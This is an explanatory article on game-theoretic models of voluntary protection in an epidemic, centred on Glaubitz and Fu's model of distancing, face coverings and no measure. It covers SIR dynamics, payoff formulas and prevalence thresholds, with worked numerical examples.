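# Modelling voluntary protection in an epidemic as a game with payoffs that depend on prevalence

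## The epidemic and the choice people face in it

When a disease passes from person to person, people who have not yet caught it can keep away from others, wear a mask, or carry on as usual. Epidemiologists call the first two non-pharmaceutical interventions, meaning measures that lower risk without medicine, a term that also covers school closures and lockdowns. Taking precautions means giving up some income, company or comfort, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people are infectious at the time. That number depends on how many people take precautions. Behavioural epidemiology is the study of this loop, and over the past twenty-five years much of it has relied on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

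In *Social dilemma of nonpharmaceutical interventions* (2024), Alina Glaubitz and Feng Fu, mathematicians at Dartmouth College, model an epidemic in which each susceptible person chooses between distancing, wearing a face covering, and taking no measure. Distancing means avoiding contact, and in the model it removes all risk of infection while it lasts. A face covering leaves contacts as they are and lowers the wearer's risk without removing it. In models of this kind, the use of a measure need not rise and fall with infections. It can rise and then fall while infections are still rising, and it can come and go several times in one epidemic.

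### The SIR model

The epidemic itself follows a scheme that goes back to W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick in the late 1920s. Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, sets out the standard form. Everyone belongs to one of three groups: the susceptible, who can catch the disease; the infected, who can pass it on; and the recovered, who are immune. S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, and they add up to 1. The share I is the prevalence. Three equations describe how the shares change:

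dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the average number of contacts per person, per unit of time, that are close enough to pass on the disease. A fraction I of those contacts are with infected people, so each susceptible person becomes infected at rate βI. Multiplying by the susceptible share S gives the rate of new infections, βSI. Infected people recover at rate γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. The equations leave out births and deaths from other causes because an outbreak is usually over before either matters much.

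The 2024 preprint *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, by Glaubitz and Fu, uses β = 10 and γ = 4 in a simulation. If the unit of time is a month, a person has ten such contacts a month and stays infectious for a quarter of a month, a little over a week.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people an infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. With β = 10 contacts per unit of time and an infectious period 1/γ of a quarter of a unit, R₀ = β/γ = 2.5. For comparison, Hethcote puts R₀ at about 16 for measles and about 5 for smallpox and polio.

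The second equation can be written as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, so infections grow while βS − γ, their growth rate, is positive. At the start S is close to 1, the growth rate is close to 6, and prevalence doubles every 0.12 units of time, or about every three and a half days if the unit is a month. The growth rate falls as people leave the susceptible group and reaches zero when S = γ/β = 0.4, at which point 60% of the population is no longer susceptible. That share, 1 − 1/R₀, is the herd immunity threshold. If more than 60% are immune before the disease arrives, each case leads on average to less than one new case and no epidemic follows.

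The height of the peak takes one more step. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dI/dS = −1 + 0.4/S. Integrating from a start at which nearly everyone is susceptible gives

I = 1 − S + 0.4 ln S

Prevalence is highest at S = 0.4, where the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.6 − 0.367 = 0.233, so 23.3% of the population is infected at the peak. The epidemic ends when I returns to zero, at the value of S below 0.4 that satisfies 1 − S + 0.4 ln S = 0. Solving this numerically gives S = 0.107, so about 10.7% of people never catch the disease and 89.3% do.

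When prevalence peaks, 60% of the population has been infected, which is the herd immunity threshold, but 23.3% is still infectious. Those people and the people they infect spread the disease to another 29% of the population as the epidemic declines, bringing the total to 89.3%. Precaution could prevent most of these later infections by keeping the number of infectious people low as the population reaches the threshold.

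### What the plain model leaves out

Hethcote lists some limits of the equations, such as treating the population as uniform and evenly mixed when children, for instance, usually have more contacts a day than adults. A more important limit for this report is that β never changes. In the running example, a susceptible person at the peak is exposed to the infection at a rate of βI = 2.3 per unit of time, or about once every thirteen days if the unit is a month. At a prevalence of 1%, the same person is exposed about once in ten months. Few people would behave the same way in both situations, and once their behaviour changes, the epidemic curve that gave the 2.3 is no longer correct.

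In *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, Breban and Vardavas (2026) use the reproduction number to distinguish a population before and after it adapts to a disease. R₀ describes a susceptible population with its ordinary habits. Once people adapt, the relevant quantity is the effective reproduction number, the average number of new infections per case given current immunity and behaviour. In practice the two are hard to separate. Hethcote estimated a value of 1.33 for the 1957 influenza in Melbourne. He assumed that the whole city was susceptible beforehand and 55% afterwards, then solved the final-size formula for the reproduction number. His estimate therefore already includes the effect of any precautions people took that year.

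*When immunity shapes decisions* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) lists peers' behaviour and media reports alongside local infection levels as influences on people's decisions. It adds that people often misjudge how immune they are.

### Choice as a game

A game between two neighbours can illustrate the vocabulary of game theory. Vera and Tomas each decide whether to go out this week or stay in. Staying in removes all risk of infection but carries a loss of 2.5, in arbitrary units. Catching the disease carries a loss of 10. If only one of them goes out, that person has a 10% risk of infection. If both go out, they also meet each other, and each has a 20% risk.

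Each person has two strategies, going out and staying in. The payoff of a strategy is what a person can expect from it, given what the other does. Here every payoff is a loss: −2.5 for staying in, −1 for going out alone (10% of 10) and −2 for going out when the other does too. Vera does better by going out whatever Tomas does, and the same holds for Tomas, so both go out. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice.

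Vera and Tomas together lose 4, but they could lose less. If Vera stayed in, she would lose 2.5 and Tomas 1, for a total of 3.5. She would lose half a unit more and he would lose one unit less, but she ignores his gain if she looks only at her own payoff. An effect on someone other than the person choosing is called an externality.

If prevalence doubles, the risks double too, to 20% alone and 40% together. The payoff from going out is then −2 alone and −4 in company. If Tomas goes out, Vera does better to stay in, and if he stays in, she does better to go out. In equilibrium exactly one of them stays in. Their costs are the same as before, and only prevalence has changed.

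Vera's choice visibly changes her neighbour Tomas's risk, but in a city no one person's choice makes a measurable difference to the epidemic. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, therefore assume that each individual takes the course of the epidemic as given and chooses the best response to it. The equilibrium is the behaviour that remains the best response when everyone adopts it. The externality is still present in a large population. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, describes it as the combined effect of many people's distancing, which lowers transmission for the whole community, including those who do nothing.

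The main reason to use a game, rather than assume that everyone does what a health authority wants, is that people are mostly self-interested and may not follow the recommended rules (Huang and Zhu, 2021, *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making*). A game models what happens when nobody enforces those rules. It assumes that people know roughly what their risk is and act on it, which is a strong assumption in the middle of an epidemic.

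### Why distancing and masks are not like vaccination

Much of the early game theory of epidemics dealt with vaccines, which have the same externality. A vaccinated person also protects the neighbours, who do not pay for it, so a private market sells too few vaccines. Breban and Vardavas trace this insight to work by the economist Tomas Philipson and collaborators in the 1990s. When vaccination is voluntary, coverage high enough to prevent outbreaks also makes the vaccine seem less worth having, and coverage then falls.

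But a vaccination is done once and cannot be undone. Glaubitz and Fu (2020) point out in *Oscillatory dynamics in the dilemma of social distancing* that people must decide repeatedly throughout the epidemic whether to distance. In the running example, suppose that 60% of a fully susceptible population takes a perfect vaccine. Each case then infects on average one other person, and the epidemic cannot grow. Suppose instead that 60% keep their distance. New infections can occur only among the other 40%, so growth also stops. But when the 60% go back to normal, nearly everyone is still susceptible, the reproduction number returns to near 2.5, and the epidemic starts again from whatever prevalence remains.

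Distancing therefore suppresses the disease only while people continue it. In the SIR model, infections are certain to fall however people behave only when the susceptible share is below γ/β, which is 40% in the example. Without a vaccine, the susceptible share can fall that far only through infection. Until then, people have a reason to relax whenever prevalence drops, and infections rise again when they do.

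People can stop wearing masks as easily as they can stop distancing, but masks protect less and interfere less with daily life. Fu said in Dartmouth's *Study Uses Game Theory to Rethink Our Pandemic Responses* (2024) that officials often go wrong by treating masking and distancing as two sides of the same coin. Someone choosing between them weighs a less disruptive measure that leaves some risk against a more disruptive one that leaves none, and the better choice may differ between 1% and 20% prevalence.

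### Where the idea came from

The first models in which behaviour responded to prevalence did not model people's decisions. After studying the 1973 cholera epidemic in Bari, Capasso and Serio (1978), in *A generalization of the Kermack-McKendrick deterministic epidemic model*, replaced the infection rate βI with one that levels off as prevalence rises. Xiao and Ruan (2007), in *Global analysis of an epidemic model with nonmonotone incidence rate*, write this rate as kI/(1 + aI), where k plays the part of β and a sets how strongly the rate levels off. With a = 10, the rate per infected person at 10% prevalence is half what it is near zero prevalence. Cabrera, Córdova-Lepe and colleagues (2021), in *An SIR-type epidemiological model that integrates social distancing as a dynamic law*, explain the levelling off as people protecting themselves when many are ill, though Xiao and Ruan note that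 crowding among the infected could also produce it. In Xiao and Ruan's own version, kI/(1 + aI²), the risk of infection falls once prevalence is high enough. They give as an example the public reaction to SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in 2003. Schnyder and colleagues call such formulas ad hoc. The objection is fair, because the modeller chooses the curve and so cannot use it to predict how the reaction would change if masks became cheaper or the disease milder.

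Game models derive people's response to prevalence from costs and benefits instead of assuming a curve for it. In 2010, Reluga modelled distancing as an investment that each person adjusts throughout an epidemic, taking its future course into account. Glaubitz and Fu's 2020 model was simpler. A susceptible person decides whether to distance by comparing the cost of distancing with the current risk of infection, and prevalence rises and falls in waves. Their 2024 model kept this comparison and added face coverings as a third strategy. This raises the number of pairwise comparisons at each level of prevalence from one to three, and wearing a mask can be worse than taking no measures when the disease is rare and worse than distancing when it is common.

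## Writing the payoffs of distancing, a face covering and no measure

In *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, Glaubitz and Fu describe each strategy by what a susceptible person can expect to lose by following it for a fixed stretch of time, the decision window. The window lasts one unit of time, the same unit in which β counts contacts. At prevalence I, the three payoffs are

distancing: −C_SD

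no measure: −C_I(1 − exp(−βI))

face covering: −C_FC − C_I(1 − exp(−β_FC I))

C_SD and C_FC are the costs of distancing and of wearing a mask for one window, and C_I is the cost of catching the disease. The term 1 − exp(−βI), where exp(x) means e to the power x, is the probability that a person who takes no measure catches the disease during the window. A mask lowers the transmission rate from β to β_FC, so replacing β with β_FC in this term gives the wearer's risk. The payoff for a face covering includes both this risk and C_FC, which the wearer always bears. Someone who distances always bears C_SD but runs no risk, so I does not appear in that payoff.

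### From a rate of infection to a risk

A susceptible person who takes no measure becomes infected at rate βI. In the running example, where β = 10, that is 0.5 per window at 5% prevalence. The chance of infection over the window is less than 50%, because a person who catches the disease early in the window cannot catch it again later. If the window is split into two halves with a 25% chance of infection in each, the chance of escaping both is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, so the risk is 44%. With ten slices and a 5% chance in each, the risk is 40.1%, and it approaches 39.3% as the slices become shorter.

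Kamau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Mathematics of Serocatalytic Models With Applications to Public Health Data*, a tutorial on inferring past infections from antibody surveys, derive the general formula. Let U be the probability that a person is still uninfected, and let λ be a constant rate of infection. Then U falls at rate λU:

dU/dt = −λU

Starting from U = 1, the solution is exp(−λt), which equals exp(−λ) after one unit of time. The risk of infection is therefore 1 − exp(−λ), and setting λ = βI gives the term in the payoffs. This risk stays below 1 however large the rate becomes. At 20% prevalence the rate in the running example is 2, so a person has on average two contacts per window that could pass on the disease. The chance of having no such contact is exp(−2), or 13.5%, so the risk is 86.5%.

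The preprint's simulations set C_I = 10 and C_FC = 1, with C_SD at either 2 or 8.5. The value β_FC = 5 is chosen here for illustration and assumes that a mask halves the transmission rate. These values give the following risks and payoffs.

| Prevalence | Risk, no measure | Risk, face covering | Payoff, no measure | Payoff, face covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | −0.95 | −1.49 |
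| 5% | 39.3% | 22.1% | −3.93 | −3.21 |
| 20% | 86.5% | 63.2% | −8.65 | −7.32 |

Distancing has a payoff of either −2 or −8.5, whatever the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, taking no measure is best in both cases. At 5% and 20%, distancing is best if its payoff is −2, and a mask is best if the payoff of distancing is −8.5.

The formula treats prevalence as constant during the window, although the exact risk depends on how prevalence changes. In the running example, if prevalence is 1% early in the epidemic and nobody takes precautions, solving the SIR equations gives a risk of about 72% over the next unit of time, compared with 9.5% from the formula, because prevalence grows so fast at that stage. The approximation is much better for the slower epidemic that Glaubitz and Fu simulated in 2020, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, where prevalence can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 in one window. It also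 improves when people take enough precautions to hold prevalence steady. The formula therefore describes people who respond to current prevalence without forecasting how it will change, unlike the people in Reluga's model, who do forecast.

### A risk proportional to prevalence

Many other models use a simpler risk term, in which the expected loss from infection is proportional to prevalence. In the notation used here, the payoff would be −C_I βI for no measure and −C_FC − C_I β_FC I for a face covering. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent dilemma and periodic oscillation in the nonlinear interplay between epidemic and behavior*, note that most earlier work assumes a linear response of this kind. Their model has one imperfect measure and the same exponential risk term as Glaubitz and Fu's.

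Three models treat risk as linear in prevalence but otherwise define payoffs differently. Nabi, Ovi and Kabir (2024), in *Analyzing evolutionary game theory in epidemic management*, study distancing and masks together and set the loss from infection to the cost of infection times the share of people who are infectious. Liu, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic*, multiply prevalence by the transmission rate and by a number for how seriously people take the risk. Stoddard, Van Egeren and colleagues (2021), in *Individually optimal choices can be collectively disastrous in COVID-19 disease control*, leave out the transmission rate and write the payoffs for a single encounter.

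That last choice affects how high a measure's cost can be before it stops being worthwhile. Stoddard and colleagues consider a measure that halves the risk of infection when 2% of people are infected. Complying is worthwhile if the measure's cost is at most 1% of the cost of an infection, since halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point. A person in the running example has ten such contacts in a window. A mask that halves the transmission rate lowers that person's risk from 18.1% to 9.5%, so it is worth wearing at a cost of up to 8.6% of the cost of infection. Both calculations use the same disease and mask, but the second spreads the cost of the mask over ten contacts.

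At low prevalence, the linear and exponential terms are nearly equal. In the running example they are 0.10 and 0.095 at 1% prevalence, 0.5 and 0.39 at 5%, and 2 and 0.86 at 20%. With C_I = 10, the linear payoff for no measure at 20% is −20, twice the loss from catching the disease, which makes no sense for someone who can catch it only once. A linear term is accurate when the decision window is so short that infection within it is unlikely.

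The benefit of a mask differs even more between the two terms. With the linear term, a mask that halves the transmission rate saves its wearer an expected loss of 2.5 at 5% prevalence and 10 at 20%. With the exponential term, it saves 1.7 and 2.3. Because the linear saving is proportional to prevalence, a mask that is worth wearing at one prevalence is also better than no measure at every higher one, which need not be true with the exponential term.

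### Only relative costs affect the choice

The unit in which a modeller expresses the costs does not affect which strategy is best. Dividing all three payoffs by C_I gives −C_SD/C_I for distancing, −(1 − exp(−βI)) for no measure and −C_FC/C_I − (1 − exp(−β_FC I)) for a face covering. Their order stays the same, so costs of 10, 1 and 8.5 for infection, a mask and distancing lead to the same choices as costs of 1,000, 100 and 850. Nabi and colleagues therefore simplify their model by setting the cost of infection to 1 and expressing the costs of distancing and masks relative to it. The absolute size of the costs can still affect how fast people switch strategies if the switching rule depends on the size of the difference between payoffs.

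The ratios are also easier to interpret than the costs. C_SD/C_I is the highest infection risk a person would accept to avoid distancing if the only alternative were no measure. With C_SD = 2 that risk is 20%, and with C_SD = 8.5 it is 85%, so someone with the higher cost finds a single window of distancing almost as bad as having the disease. C_FC/C_I is the smallest reduction in risk for which a mask is worth wearing, here ten percentage points. In the table, a mask reduces the risk by 4.6 points at 1% prevalence and by 17.2 points at 5%, so it is worth wearing at 5% but not at 1%.

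Expressing the costs in money gives them a concrete scale. Pejó and Biczok (2020), in *Corona Games*, consider a worker whose employer tests her every day and sends her home for a week without pay if the test is positive. They set her cost of infection, C_I, at 1,000 dollars, roughly an average American's weekly earnings. On that scale, distancing costs of 2 and 8.5 correspond to 200 and 850 dollars per window. The 1,000 dollars covers only lost pay, but if the worker also feared serious illness, C_I would be higher and both distancing costs would be smaller relative to it.

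### Where the game lies

None of the three payoffs includes the number of people who distance or wear masks, so a susceptible person who knows the prevalence can find the best strategy from the costs and transmission rates, whatever others are doing at that moment. The choice resembles buying insurance, where a person compares a certain cost with an uncertain loss. Vera and Tomas's situation was different because Tomas's presence outdoors directly raised Vera's risk that week.

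Other people's choices matter because they determine later prevalence. Suppose prevalence is 5%, 90% of the population is susceptible, and everyone makes the same choice for a tenth of a unit of time, or three days if the unit is a month. If all susceptible people take no measure, prevalence rises to about 8%. If they all wear masks with β_FC = 5, it rises only to about 5.2%. If they all keep their distance, nobody new is infected and prevalence falls to about 3.4% as infected people recover. A person who then takes no measure for the next window has a risk of infection of about 55% in the first case, 41% in the second and 28% in the third.

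The payoffs therefore form a game only when combined with the epidemic equations. One person's effect on later prevalence is negligible, so nobody has a selfish reason to consider it, and the payoffs alone do not show this externality. In some other models, including that of Liu, Sieber and colleagues, a person's payoff also depends directly on whether an infected contact is taking precautions.

### What the assumptions rule out

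Glaubitz and Fu assume that distancing protects completely. In practice, people who keep their distance still shop, see doctors and live with others. Dartmouth reports that when Fu's group analysed public sentiment during COVID-19, it defined social distancing to include small gatherings at which people stay six feet apart, which lowers the risk without removing it. In *The Effect of Risk Perception on the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic Influenza Dynamics*, Poletti, Ajelli and Merler (2011) instead assume that cautious people reduce their exposure, by avoiding crowds or washing their hands more often, but still face some risk.

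The effect of incomplete protection depends on the cost of distancing. Suppose that distancing leaves a tenth of the transmission rate, so that people who distance still face a rate of 1 × I. If distancing costs 2, it begins to have a higher payoff than no measure at a prevalence of about 2.6%, compared with 2.2% when protection is complete. If it costs 8.5, it never does, because it can lower the risk by at most 70 percentage points, which is worth 7 units. The preprint's case of expensive distancing therefore depends on protection being almost complete.

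Glaubitz and Fu's payoffs also include only the protection a mask gives its wearer. In Pejó and Biczók's game, cloth and surgical masks protect other people, and only valved respirators, which cost much more, protect the wearer. A mask that protected only others would be useless in Glaubitz and Fu's game, because β_FC would equal β and the wearer would bear C_FC without any benefit. In Nabi and colleagues' model, masks on infected people also reduce transmission, so the risk to an unmasked person depends on how many infected people wear one.

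Only susceptible people choose whether to take precautions in Glaubitz and Fu's game, so infected people cannot choose to wear masks. This fits self-interest, since recovered people are immune and infected people cannot avoid an infection they already have, but it assumes that people know which group they belong to. Stoddard and colleagues cite studies that attribute up to 40% of SARS-CoV-2 transmission to people who have no symptoms or have not yet developed them. Many of those people would believe they were susceptible and might be keeping their distance, whereas infected people in the game mix as usual until they recover. *Interactions between immuno-epidemiology and individual decision-making for nonpharmaceutical interventions* (Saad-Roy, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who wrongly think they are immune may drop precautions, catch the disease and pass it on, while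 people who underestimate their immunity may take unnecessary precautions. Liu, Sieber and colleagues let everyone choose, including the infected and the recovered, with payoffs that do not depend on the chooser's own health.

Costs are constant over time and equal for everyone, a simplification that Glaubitz and Fu acknowledge. Constant costs leave out fatigue, which would raise C_SD the longer people kept their distance, and full hospitals, which would raise C_I. Equal costs mean that everyone prefers the same strategy at any prevalence, except where two strategies have the same payoff. Real populations are more likely to split between strategies because costs differ from person to person. Suppose that distancing costs 8.5 and prevalence is 5%. A person with C_I = 10 does best with a mask, as in the table. An older person for whom infection is four times as bad, with C_I = 40, would expect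 to lose 15.7 with no measure and 9.8 with a mask, so distancing is best. In a game with equal costs, a mixture of masks and distancing arises only because people are indifferent or have not yet switched.

Glaubitz and Fu describe these costs as perceived, and Stoddard and colleagues warn that perceived and actual costs can differ widely. Someone may find a mask intolerable or think a dangerous infection is no worse than a cold. Payoffs based on perceived costs predict what that person will do, which may not be what is good for them. Perceived costs also give the modeller more freedom, because they cannot be estimated from hospital records and almost any choice is consistent with some pair of costs.

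The risk term assumes that people know β and the current prevalence. Liu, Zheng and colleagues relax this assumption by multiplying the infection rate by a factor that is above 1 when people overestimate it. With a factor of 2 and a prevalence of 5%, a person in the running example would estimate the risk at 63% rather than 39%. *Planning horizon affects prophylactic decision-making and epidemic dynamics* (2016) has a similar factor for prevalence and cites the 2003 SARS outbreak as a reason for it. China recorded about 5,300 cases, yet people in Guangzhou stayed indoors or wore masks outside. Even if all those patients had been ill at once, they would have been about four in a million of China's population. With β = 10, the risk over one window would be about 4 in 100,000, and staying in would be worthwhile only for someone who thought infection at least 25,000 times as bad as a window of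 distancing. Prevalence in Guangzhou was presumably higher than the national average, but explaining the response would still require an exaggerated sense of risk, a great fear of the disease or both.

People may also rely on old or distant information. Poletti and colleagues replace current prevalence with a perceived prevalence based on past cases, with older cases counting less. In such a model, people can stay cautious after infections have fallen. Saad-Roy and colleagues add that if people follow national news or social media more than conditions around them, their precautions may have little to do with local infections.

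Finally, the game leaves out the option of both distancing and wearing a mask. Because distancing is assumed to protect completely, the combination would have a payoff of −C_SD − C_FC, which is C_FC less than distancing alone. The combination could be worthwhile if distancing protected only partially. If distancing left 30% of the transmission rate and a mask halved what remained, then at 20% prevalence adding the mask would lower the risk from 45% to 26%, a benefit of 1.9 units for a cost of 1.

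According to Dartmouth, Fu and Glaubitz recommend, based on their work, layering lighter measures such as masks and moderate reductions in contact. None of the three strategies combines measures in this way, so their payoffs cannot show whether people would choose to do so. In the model of Nabi and colleagues, distancing lowers the infection rate of both masked and unmasked people, so the two measures can work together.

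The payoffs also omit mandates and the wish to do what others do. A fine for neither distancing nor wearing a mask would be easy to include as a cost in the payoff for no measure. Liu, Zheng and colleagues represent social pressure with a term that rewards people for choosing what most others choose, so the payoff depends directly on other people's current behaviour.

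## Calculating the prevalence thresholds and the measure people prefer

In Glaubitz and Fu's game, prevalence is the only part of a susceptible person's payoffs that changes during the epidemic, so the ranking of the strategies can change only at a prevalence where two of them have equal payoffs. As prevalence rises, distancing becomes better than taking no measure at I1 and better than wearing a face covering at I2. Wearing a face covering and taking no measure can have equal payoffs at two prevalences, I3 and I4, and the face covering is better only between them.

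### Distancing against no measure and against a mask

Distancing and no measure pay the same when the cost of distancing equals the expected loss from infection:

C_SD = C_I(1 − exp(−βI))

Dividing by C_I and rearranging gives exp(−βI) = 1 − C_SD/C_I. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by −β gives

I1 = −(1/β) ln(1 − C_SD/C_I)

The payoff of taking no measure falls as prevalence rises, while the payoff of distancing stays constant, so distancing is better than no measure only when prevalence is above the threshold I1.

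With β = 10 and C_I = 10, a distancing cost of 2 gives I1 = −0.1 × ln 0.8 = 0.0223, or 2.2%. A cost of 8.5 gives −0.1 × ln 0.15 = 0.190, or 19.0%. The threshold rises more than eightfold for a roughly fourfold rise in cost because each further rise in prevalence adds less to the risk. In a model with risk proportional to prevalence, I1 would be C_SD/(βC_I), which gives 2.0% and 8.5%. The two models therefore give similar thresholds when the distancing cost is low, but the proportional model's threshold is less than half as high when the cost is high.

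The comparison with a mask follows the same steps. The payoffs are equal when C_SD = C_FC + C_I(1 − exp(−β_FC I)), so

I2 = −(1/β_FC) ln(1 − (C_SD − C_FC)/C_I)

Distancing costs C_SD − C_FC more than a mask but removes the risk that a mask leaves. When prevalence is above I2, that risk outweighs the extra cost, so people prefer distancing. With a mask that halves the transmission rate (β_FC = 5) and costs 1, I2 is 2.1% when distancing costs 2 and 27.7% when it costs 8.5. A mask that cuts the transmission rate by 90% (β_FC = 1) raises these thresholds to 10.5% and 139%. Prevalence cannot exceed 100%, so when distancing costs 8.5, people never prefer it to the more effective mask.

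If distancing has a lower cost than a mask, the formula gives a negative I2, and distancing is better than a mask at every prevalence. This could apply to someone who works from home, sees few people anyway and cannot bear wearing a mask. The rest of this section assumes that a mask has the lower cost.

### A mask against no measure

A mask and no measure pay the same when

exp(−β_FC I) − exp(−βI) = C_FC/C_I

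The left side is the reduction in risk that a mask gives its wearer. It is zero at zero prevalence, where both exponentials equal 1, and close to zero at very high prevalence, where both exponentials are close to zero. In between, it rises to a single peak and falls again. If the peak is higher than C_FC/C_I, the curve crosses that level twice, at I3 on the way up and at I4 on the way down. The next section explains why a mask becomes less useful at high prevalence.

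This equation usually has no closed-form solution, but it does when a mask halves the transmission rate. If u = exp(−5I), then exp(−10I) = u², and the equation with C_FC/C_I = 0.1 becomes u − u² = 0.1. Its solutions are u = 0.887 and u = 0.113, which give I3 = 2.4% and I4 = 43.7%.

For other masks a numerical search takes a few steps. The peak lies at

I = ln(β/β_FC)/(β − β_FC)

so I3 lies below that prevalence and I4 above it. With β_FC = 4 the peak is at 15.3%. The reduction in risk is 5.6 percentage points at 1% prevalence and 10.4 points at 2%, so I3, where it equals 10 points, lies between them. Halving the interval repeatedly gives 1.9%. The same search above the peak gives I4 = 56.7%. A good place to start looking for I3 is C_FC/(C_I(β − β_FC)), the threshold under a linear risk term, which is always too low. Here it gives 1.7%, close to the true value, but the error grows as masks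 get worse. With β_FC = 7.5 it gives 4.0%, about half the true 8.1%.

### The least effective mask anyone would wear

A mask is never better than no measure if the largest reduction in risk it can give is worth less than its cost. *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* gives this condition as an equation in β and β_FC that the reader has to solve numerically. The condition is simpler when written in terms of the ratio r = β_FC/β, the share of the transmission rate that remains when a person wears a mask.

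At the peak, βI = −ln r/(1 − r). Substituting this into the two exponentials gives exp(−β_FC I) = r^(r/(1−r)) and exp(−βI) = r^(1/(1−r)). Since 1/(1 − r) is exactly one more than r/(1 − r), the second quantity is r times the first, and their difference is (1 − r)·r^(r/(1−r)). I3 and I4 therefore exist only if

C_FC/C_I < (1 − r)·r^(r/(1−r))

For a mask that halves the transmission rate, the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nobody would wear such a mask if it cost more than a quarter as much as an infection, however common the disease became. The limit falls quickly as masks get worse:

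| Share of the transmission rate the mask removes | Highest worthwhile cost, as a share of the cost of infection | Prevalence at which the mask helps most (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 25.6% |
| 75% | 47% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 13.9% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 10.5% |

The same condition also shows how effective a mask must be at a given cost. If C_FC/C_I is 0.1, the two sides are equal at r = 0.761, so a mask has to remove at least 24% of the transmission rate. With β = 10, that means bringing β_FC down to 7.61. In an example in the preprint with C_I = 5 and C_FC = 2, the mask costs 40% as much as an infection and has to remove at least 68% of the transmission rate. When the relative cost is very small, the required reduction is about e (2.7) times that cost, so a mask that costs 1% as much as an infection has to remove about 2.7%.

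Glaubitz (2024) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Exploring Group Behavior through Evolutionary Game Theory* that the public accepts an imperfect measure only if it reaches a certain effectiveness. In the formula, the required effectiveness depends on the measure's cost, which includes discomfort, so making a mask more comfortable can lead people to use it even if it filters no better.

### From thresholds to a preferred measure

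Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a mask also has to compete with distancing. Working out the best strategy at every prevalence takes four steps:

1. Compare C_FC/C_I with (1 − r)·r^(r/(1−r)). If the cost ratio is higher, leave the mask out and go straight to I1.
2. Calculate I1 and I2 from their formulas and find I3 and I4 numerically.
3. Put the thresholds in order. They divide the scale from 0 to 100% into intervals, and any threshold above 100% drops out.
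4. Choose one prevalence inside each interval and compare the three payoffs there. The result holds for the whole interval.

With C_SD = 2 and β_FC = 4, the thresholds in increasing order are I3 = 1.9%, I1 = 2.2%, I2 = 2.6% and I4 = 56.7%. Distancing has an expected loss of 2 at every prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the expected losses are 0.95 with no measure and 1.39 with a mask, so no measure is best. At 2%, they are 1.81 and 1.77, so the mask is best. At 2.5%, distancing is better than no measure, which has a loss of 2.21, but the mask is still best, with a loss of 1.95. At 10%, the losses are 6.32 with no measure and 4.30 with a mask, so distancing is best. At 60%, the mask is worse than no measure, with a loss of 10.09 against 9.98, but this does not affect behaviour because distancing is still best.

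In this example, the best strategy changes at only two of the four thresholds, I3 and I2. At I1 and I4, two inferior strategies swap ranks.

### Why only four orderings are possible

Four thresholds could in principle come in 24 different orders. *Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* finds only the following, numbered as in the preprint:

| Ordering | Best strategy as prevalence rises |
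|---|---|
| (i) I2 < I1 < I3 < I4 | no measure up to I1, then distancing |
| (ii) I3 < I1 < I2 < I4 | no measure up to I3, a mask up to I2, then distancing |
| (iii) I2 < I1, and I3 and I4 do not exist | no measure up to I1, then distancing |
| (iv) I3 < I4 < I2 < I1 | no measure up to I3, a mask up to I4, no measure again up to I1, then distancing |

The preprint's argument starts with the case where I1 and I2 coincide. All three strategies then have the same payoff at that prevalence, so it must also be I3 or I4. The orderings follow from comparing the strategies at each tie. Suppose prevalence is I1, where distancing and no measure have the same payoff. If a mask is better than no measure there, it is also better than distancing. Distancing needs a higher prevalence to overtake the mask, so I2 lies above I1. At I2, distancing and the mask have the same payoff and both are better than no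 measure, so I2, like I1, lies between I3 and I4, which gives ordering (ii).

If a mask is worse than no measure at I1, it is also worse than distancing, and I2 lies below I1. Then neither threshold falls between I3 and I4. They also cannot lie on opposite sides of that range, because within it a mask would be better than no measure, no measure better than distancing, and distancing better than a mask, which is impossible. So I1 and I2 are both below I3, as in ordering (i), or both above I4, as in ordering (iv). If I3 and I4 do not exist, ordering (iii) holds.

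Orderings (i) and (iii) lead to the same best choice at every prevalence. They differ in what a person would do if they could not distance, for example because their job requires contact. That person would wear a mask when prevalence is between I3 and I4 under ordering (i), but would never wear one under ordering (iii).

### Which ordering applies

A mask is the best strategy over some range, with distancing taking over directly from it, when I2 is higher than I1. From the two formulas this happens when

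β_FC/β < ln(1 − (C_SD − C_FC)/C_I) / ln(1 − C_SD/C_I)

For C_SD = 2, with the mask cost still at 1, the right side is ln 0.9/ln 0.8 = 0.472, so people who can distance at that cost would choose a mask only if it cut the transmission rate by at least 53%. If distancing were not an option, a 24% cut would be enough. When β_FC is between 4.72 and 7.61, a mask is better than no measure at some prevalences, but distancing is better than both. The effectiveness a mask needs therefore depends on the costs of both measures.

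For C_SD = 8.5 the right side is ln 0.25/ln 0.15 = 0.731, so a mask with β_FC below 7.31 is best until distancing becomes better. If β_FC is between 7.31 and 7.61, the mask is best over a limited range of prevalence, after which taking no measure is best again until prevalence reaches I1. Above 7.61 the mask is never the best choice.

The cost of distancing thus determines whether people use moderately effective masks. If the cost is low, people start distancing before a mask becomes worthwhile as prevalence rises. If it is high, the mask stops being worthwhile before distancing starts to be. With these values of C_I and C_FC, the two cases meet at C_SD = 6.81, where all four thresholds coincide at a prevalence of 11.4% for the least effective worthwhile mask.

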